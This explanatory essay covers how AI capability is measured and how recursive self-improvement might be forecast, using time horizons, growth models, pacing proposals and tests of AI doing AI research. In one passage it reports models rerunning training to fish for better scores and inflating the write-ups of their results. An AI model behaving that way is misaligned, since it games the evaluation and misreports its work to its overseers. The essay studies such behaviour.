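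The choice of scale already affects estimates of how much AI progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates a 90% acceleration from April 2024 on Epoch's capability index, a continually updated version of the same score with different units, and a 40% acceleration from October 2024 on a measure based on the length of tasks. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find a much larger change in how well OpenAI's models predict text before later training. This has improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. It's safe to say that progress has sped up on all three measures, but no single figure describes by how much.

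Even with a fixed measure, a real acceleration is hard to distinguish from noise. Ho and colleagues simulated histories in which progress suddenly doubled in speed, and under moderate noise their method detected the change within two or three months. It also gave false positives in 38% of the simulated histories that had no acceleration.

Forecasts of dates avoid the problem of scale. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses two milestones: AI that matches the best human AI researchers, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. If the second came three months after the first, that gap would be the same on any capability scale. A forecast of an intelligence explosion can therefore be definite without a unit of intelligence, if the forecaster specifies what the machines will be able to do and when.

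### Human working time as a unit

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in hours. It gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model may finish it in minutes.

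METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Hours have a real zero and equal intervals, so a claim about doubling makes sense here. But it's a claim about the length of tasks. An eight-hour horizon is twice a four-hour one, and it doesn't follow that the model is twice as capable. Ho and colleagues found that capability scores predict horizons fairly well, using

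time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 C − 4.58)

Capabilities of 1.55, 2.10 and 2.65 are evenly spaced, about a year apart at the frontier's usual pace. The formula converts them into horizons of 3 minutes, 24 minutes and 3 hours, so progress that looks steady on a plot of capability looks like an explosion on a plot of hours.

The formula has held up well so far. Ho and colleagues extended their straight line to about 4.4 units in October 2028, and it passes through 3.35 in November 2026. The formula converts 3.35 units into about 40 hours, the same work week that METR's update found. The match may be partly luck, because METR changed its tasks in the meantime, but a score that predicts results on other people's tests a year ahead is measuring something.

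The horizon measures something narrower than "work", though. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from capability scores with data on how people inside OpenAI and Google use AI for real work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half of progress at METR's rate. Naam adds that the gap is growing, so horizons on real work aren't following the benchmarks at a fixed delay.

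Human working time also becomes a less certain measure as models improve, because METR's new tasks include some that it *estimates* would take people far longer than the original ones. A task that no person can do has no human working time, so hours are an awkward unit for machines that far surpass humans.

### One number or several

Ho and colleagues say that no single number can fully describe what a model can do. Claude models do better than their capability scores predict on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. In 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found that it took two underlying numbers to account for most of the differences in benchmark results. One was roughly general capability, and he called the other "Claudiness", a profile of strong programming with weak vision and mathematics.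 Ryan Burnell and colleagues had found three in 2023, in results from 29 language models on 27 tasks, and interpreted them as reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling.

The first factor is still useful when there is a second or third. Ho and colleagues' single number accounts for 81% of the variation in scores, on average, across benchmarks with more than 40 results. But the result depends on which benchmarks people choose. If someone splits a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, it counts twice in the fit, even though the models' answers are the same.

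Dan Hendrycks and colleagues chose their tests more deliberately in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025). They define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence and weight each at 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. This meets Cegłowski's demand for a definition, though it refers to humans, as he said any definition would. It can't describe an intelligence explosion because its maximum score, 100%, means human level. And because the weights are equal, a system with nine perfect abilities and no long-term memory would score 90%, though it might be useless for a job that lasts a month.

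Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly about the word "general" in December 2025. LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, said that general intelligence doesn't exist, because people use the phrase for human intelligence, which is highly specialized. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialize somewhat, but said that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun answered that they disagreed mostly about vocabulary, and that a brain would be terribly inefficient at most of what it could learn in principle. He's probably right that the disagreement is mostly about vocabulary. Both could accept every benchmark result in this section, and neither view implies that machines can't surpass people at the things people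 care about.

The words "under stated conditions" also matter, because changing the conditions can change the order of the models as well as the distances between them. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test that puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all the environments and the leading models scored under 1%. In November 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, so Fable is ahead of Astra's standard run but well behind its adapted one. If ARC-AGI-3 had a slope of 1, a score of 70.3% would put Astra 0.86 units above the test's difficulty, whereas 100% would give no finite figure.

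High scores also don't guarantee good work on tasks that are hard to grade. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its capability index.

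This unevenness makes "human level" a poor name for a single moment, since a model may surpass people in programming years before it surpasses them in judgment. The unevenness is a weaker objection to the idea of machines that keep improving, because their abilities can all improve at different speeds.

### Whether greater ability has a price

Cegłowski suggested that human-level intelligence might be a tradeoff, and imagined minds that become too despairing or contemplative to do anything. His suggestion could also mean, more modestly, that getting better at some things makes a mind worse at others.

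Defining intelligence as measured capability changes the first of these. A brilliant machine that never finished anything would score low, so by this definition it wouldn't be capable. The forecast then becomes that scores will level off as machines get smarter, but so far they have kept rising. The time horizon is especially good evidence because a model that lost interest halfway would fail the long tasks first, and models have been improving on those. Amodei, whose proposal comes up below, writes that AI is surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain", and nobody has reported that these systems abandon their tasks to contemplate. This is weak evidence about minds far beyond ours, though.

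"Claudiness", which pairs strong programming with weak vision and mathematics, is little evidence for the modest version, because Burnham's method would produce something like it anyway. The method first removes whatever makes models good at everything, so in the differences that remain, a model must be ahead on some tests and behind on others. Ho and colleagues suggest that the pattern arises because companies optimize their models for different things. A company that spends its training budget on code has less to spend on images, but it can still improve both with a bigger budget or better methods, as the rise in overall scores suggests.

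In a real tradeoff, improving one ability would damage another, however much anyone spent. None of these results show that. Weak judgment alongside strong programming would show a tradeoff only if judgment got worse *because* programming got better.

### A waiting period that needs a measure

A proposed law now depends on a scale of capability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlines American legislation for the companies that build the most advanced AI. He thinks it would be dangerous for a company to let models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. But models already help with routine parts of the work, so he wants the law to draw a line somewhere between the two. He suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a new model with "significantly greater capabilities"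 to improve future ones.

Somebody has to decide what "significantly greater" means. Lifland estimates that the wait would cause a delay of about two months for AI that matches the best AI researchers, and three and a half to five months for AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. He assumes, generously, that the wait would apply to every small improvement. If it applied only to large improvements, a company could release a series of slightly better models and never have to wait. Comparing each new model with the last one that had completed a wait, instead of its immediate predecessor, would close that loophole.

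One candidate for the measure is pretraining loss. A language model learns to predict text before it is trained to solve problems, and its loss is lower when it gives higher probabilities to the words that actually come next. Researchers often express this as perplexity. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that he acknowledged several problems. One is that loss has an unknown floor, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Loss therefore has a limit, as Cegłowski suspected intelligence does,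 but models could become far more useful while loss barely changed.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gives the company's answer to Pachocki. He objects that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which rewards teach a model to solve problems and write code. Faisal (2026) reports the figures in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have losses between about 0.902 and 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable.

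Kaplan's other objections concern how companies would respond. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, says he thinks they could make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Larsen and colleagues observe that a model could surely be extremely capable without using the letter Z, though it would predict ordinary text badly whenever a Z came up. Companies might also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behavior.

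He would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a capability score after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. The capability score is the obvious way to decide whether a model is "significantly" stronger, but companies and regulators could easily disagree about whether a model had passed a given threshold. A comment on *Over eight months of progress in two*, a LessWrong post, gives the slope of Anthropic's trend as about 13.6 points a year, so a threshold of seven points would represent about six months of ordinary progress. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 with a range from 151.5 to 158.4, which is almost as wide as that threshold.

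The score also averages over abilities that have little to do with building AI. A model could gain seven points by getting better at reading images, or gain only two while getting much better at running experiments. Kaplan's estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research is harder to make, but it's closer to what Amodei wants to control.

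## Recursive self-improvement described without the word "intelligence"

A forecaster who finds "intelligence" too vague can ask instead about the ability to do AI research. David Chalmers tried something like this in *The Singularity* (2010), six years before Cegłowski's talk. He first defends the intelligence explosion in the usual terms, then starts again for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single thing or that anyone can measure it in machines.

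### A capacity that amplifies itself

Chalmers's second version needs two capacities, which he calls G and H. G amplifies itself, meaning that a system with more of it is at least proportionately better at creating systems that have it. H is something people care about, and a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H. If people can build a system with more G than they have themselves, that system can build one with even more, and H rises along with G. Chalmers suggests programming ability for G and some specific kind of reasoning for H, whereas the usual argument uses intelligence for both.

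Describing recursive self-improvement without the word "intelligence" addresses Cegłowski's complaint that the word has many meanings. A forecaster can pick one ability from his list, skill at designing AI, and refer only to that ability throughout the forecast. The forecaster then has to argue separately that this skill goes together with other abilities.

Good started from a machine that surpassed people at everything. Chalmers points out that a system far below human level overall could in principle begin recursive self-improvement if it could improve itself or design better systems.

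Chalmers thinks a critic's best chance is to deny that G amplifies itself for long. Perhaps a 10% gain makes possible only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine would be better than its designer, but the total gain would never exceed about 21%. He also concedes that an argument that works when G is measured on one scale will almost certainly fail if G is rescaled in some other way, so G needs a natural unit, or at least one people have reason to care about.

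### Returns on reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, thinks it's a mistake to begin with a definition. He imagines early scientists who ask why fire is hot. If somebody asks what they mean by "fire", they can point at the bright stuff coming out of the sticks. If they defined it as the release of phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought escaped from burning things, they would build a wrong theory into the question. He accepts that his own definition, efficient cross-domain optimization, may not suit this subject, because it measures in bits, which don't correspond very directly to most of what history records.

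He asks instead about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional work an AI system gets back when it puts its work into better algorithms or more computing power. He illustrates the idea with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each splitting atom released neutrons that could split others, and the reaction's growth depended on *k*, the average number of neutrons that eventually resulted from each one. If *k* was below 1, the reaction died away. Enrico Fermi's team ran the reactor at a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron output doubled every two minutes.

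For AI, Yudkowsky describes three possibilities:

- In a "fizzle", each round of work returns less than the last. He gives the example of returns that rise only with the logarithm of the work invested. If 1,000 units of work return about 10 units (the base-2 logarithm of 1,000), reinvesting those 10 raises the return by about a hundredth of a unit.
- In "combustion", returns stay slightly above break-even, as they have for the world economy, and AI gradually speeds up growth.
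- In an "explosion", returns are far above break-even, and an AI system can reinvest them quickly without first having to build chip factories.

Yudkowsky doesn't want anyone to treat the reactor as evidence about AI, but it shows why the size of the return matters more than what we call the thing returned.

Bostrom has a similar formula, which *Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion of his book, sets out:

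rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

"Optimization power" here means the effort that goes into improving the system, not the quantity Yudkowsky measures in bits. "Recalcitrance" is how hard it is to make the system smarter. If effort doubles and recalcitrance triples, improvement slows to two-thirds of its former rate. The formula rightly compares growth in effort with growth in difficulty, but "intelligence" is still on the left-hand side. To calculate anything, we need to replace it with something that has a unit.

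### A growth model for AI software

One candidate is software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a company can get out of a given amount of computing power. Efficiency has doubled when the company can do the same work with half the computing power. Call software efficiency S and research effort R. Economists who study innovation use a model in which

growth rate of S = a · R^λ · S^(−β)

Here a is a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If researchers get in each other's way or repeat each other's work, λ is lower. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate from the same effort.

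Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can do twice as much research, so R rises in proportion to S. Substituting S for R gives

growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ − β)

Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is greater than 1. Here r is the returns to research, the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

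Assuming the first doubling takes 12 months and λ is 1, the table shows how many months each later doubling takes for three values of β.

| Doubling | β = 0.5 (r = 2) | β = 1 (r = 1) | β = 1.5 (r = 0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 8.5 | 12 | 17 |
| Third | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 12 | 34 |
| Fifth | 3 | 12 | 48 |
| Total | 34 | 60 | 135 |

All three columns describe recursive self-improvement, because AI systems improve AI systems in each, but only the column with r = 2 could lead to an explosion. A 32-fold gain takes less than three years when r is 2 and more than eleven when r is 0.67. The formula can't hold forever when r is 2, because infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months and efficiency would become infinite. Real limits would stop the doublings before then, since training a model takes time and no program can do useful work without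 computation.

The condition r > 1 is a version of antigonus's condition on f(x, x + 1), that each step must take less time than the one before. But efficiency has a unit, so people can try to estimate r from data. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research nonprofit, estimated that r would be about 1.2 when AI takes over the research, but they considered anything from 0.4 to 3.6 plausible. With λ still at 1, successive doublings take 12, 10.7 and 9.5 months if r is 1.2, and 12, 34 and 96 months if r is 0.4. Epoch AI's earlier estimates for particular kinds of software, such as chess engines and image classifiers, also fell on both sides of 1.

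Cegłowski's doubt about whether there's a quantity to maximize doesn't apply to r, but his more general objection that "we don't even know" still does. The plausible values of r include some that would lead to an explosion and others that would lead to progress that fizzles out.

### Experiments need computers

The calculation above assumes that research effort doubles when the AI systems can do twice as much thinking. But researchers also have to run experiments, often by training a model and testing it, and a fixed stock of computers limits how many they can run.

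Readers of a post by Thomas Kwa of METR discuss the same problem in programming. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and half on other work, and each project needs both in fixed proportion. Even if coding became instantaneous, they could finish at most twice as many projects. Waiting for experiments could similarly hold back an AI doing research, however fast it thought.

A milder version allows extra thinking to make up for some of the missing experiments, for example by choosing them better. Suppose doubling the thinking, with experiments held fixed, raises research effort by 59% (a factor of 2 to the power 2/3). Then r has to exceed 1.5, rather than 1, for progress to accelerate. With r at 2, the doublings would take 12, 10.7 and 9.5 months instead of 12, 8.5 and 6. If thinking couldn't replace experiments at all, research effort would reach a limit and progress would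 eventually slow down, whatever the value of r.

More efficient software might also let researchers run experiments with less computing power, in which case fixed hardware would hold research back less. That works if small experiments are informative, but not if researchers have to test ideas on models close to the size of the best ones. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined this in 2025 with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and their two models gave opposite answers. In the basic model, computing power and researchers could substitute for each other, but in the one that allowed for the growing size of the best models, research needed both. The objection is therefore serious, but the data don't yet show how much limited hardware slows research.

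### Tests of AI as a researcher

The model also assumes that AI systems can do the research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested this directly. Epoch AI chose a recent training technique called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own mistakes, and asked AI models that had never seen the paper on it to invent something as good. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of time on GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

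On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but it made training much slower, and adjusting for this reduces the figure to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, which Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups made the results look better and more original than they were.

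Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training and still didn't match its results, so having ideas wasn't the only difficulty. The test covers only one technique, though, and is unusually demanding because most AI research doesn't produce a method this good.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whole research projects. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when a table of data no longer resembles a model's training data. They gave each question to Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for running the model, and additional money for experiments. The original authors graded the papers Claude wrote on a conference's six-point scale, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

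The agents did all the engineering, which most of the coauthors had not expected. They searched the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But one planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration and settled on an approach after 5. Both abandoned promising ideas after small, weak tests, and both left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. The human graders knew that an AI had written the papers, which could have made their grading harsher, but a second run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in much the same ways.

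These results alone would make it hard to believe that AI was speeding up AI research very much. But an assistant can speed up a project it couldn't carry out alone, and there is now evidence from inside a company that AI is doing this for AI research.

### One company's speed-up

That evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team studied internal data on Anthropic's models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change.

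The estimate is fairly fragile. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 if that analysis includes other companies' models. METR also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR is right, AI by itself has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. They write for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the figure surprised them. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November 2026 below 4%. They all now expect that in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, a company will have AI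 that it would keep over the world's best human researchers if it had to choose. Most of their simpler methods extend recent trends and put this between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

A speed-up of 1.7 describes how fast progress is now, so it is not an estimate of r, which determines whether progress will keep accelerating once AI does all the research. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 1.5, so that r is only 0.67. If AI tripled a company's research effort, progress would at first be three times as fast. But after one doubling of efficiency, improvements would be 2.8 times harder to find, and nearly all the speed-up would be gone. Anthropic's computing power is also growing, so its recent progress doesn't show what would happen on fixed hardware.

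METR's most relevant finding for r, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that it observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That counts against a low r and against a severe shortage of experiments, at least for the next year or so. It's weaker evidence about what would happen after several more doublings. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year *if* the acceleration compounds, and r is supposed to indicate whether it does.

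Cotra also describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic will count progress as dramatically accelerated when its models' overall capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and when the automation of research is a plausible cause. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. People can dispute the measurement, but they don't need a definition of intelligence to understand the threshold.

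### Where the vagueness returns

"Research ability" is narrower than "intelligence", but it too covers many skills. Epoch AI has divided the work of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates how far current AI automates each on a scale from 0 to 5. An average of these ratings could be misleading. If AI did 59 of 60 tasks perfectly and people still had to do the last one, progress could depend mostly on how quickly they did it.

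The skills the agents lacked are also the ones people find hardest to define. Kirgis and colleagues report that they disagree among themselves about whether the failures came from a lack of creativity, poor judgment or getting locked into a belief, and that they have no agreed meanings for these terms. They add that nobody knows how much AI development requires open-ended research rather than steady improvement on a fixed measure. If steady improvement is enough, AI could greatly speed up its own development without anyone defining creativity.

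It can also be hard to tell what counts as an improvement. Fable 5's repeated runs raised its score without making the method better. Even experts judging ordinary papers often disagree. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same submissions, and the results implied that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks the lines of code its staff change, the experiments they run and its models' capability scores. A company could double the first two without learning anything new. Kinniment and colleagues at METR find that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

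This problem is less serious than Cegłowski's original one, because practical results eventually expose a bad measure. If a reported improvement doesn't let the next model do more with the same computing power, it adds no growth in the growth model. But this check is slow and expensive, and a forecaster who needs r today can't wait for it.

The remaining step is from skill at AI research to power over everything else, which is Chalmers's link between G and H. He regards the link as an open question for each ability, and thinks it is more plausible for doing science than for being happy. He notes that one type of system in which the abilities rise together would be enough. Today's language models may be such a type, since many of their scores have risen together. But METR's doubling applies to well-defined tasks, and nobody has shown a similar acceleration in negotiation, political judgment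 or running a company. Lifland and colleagues forecast the two separately. They all expect the AI researcher in 2027, but give only a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.
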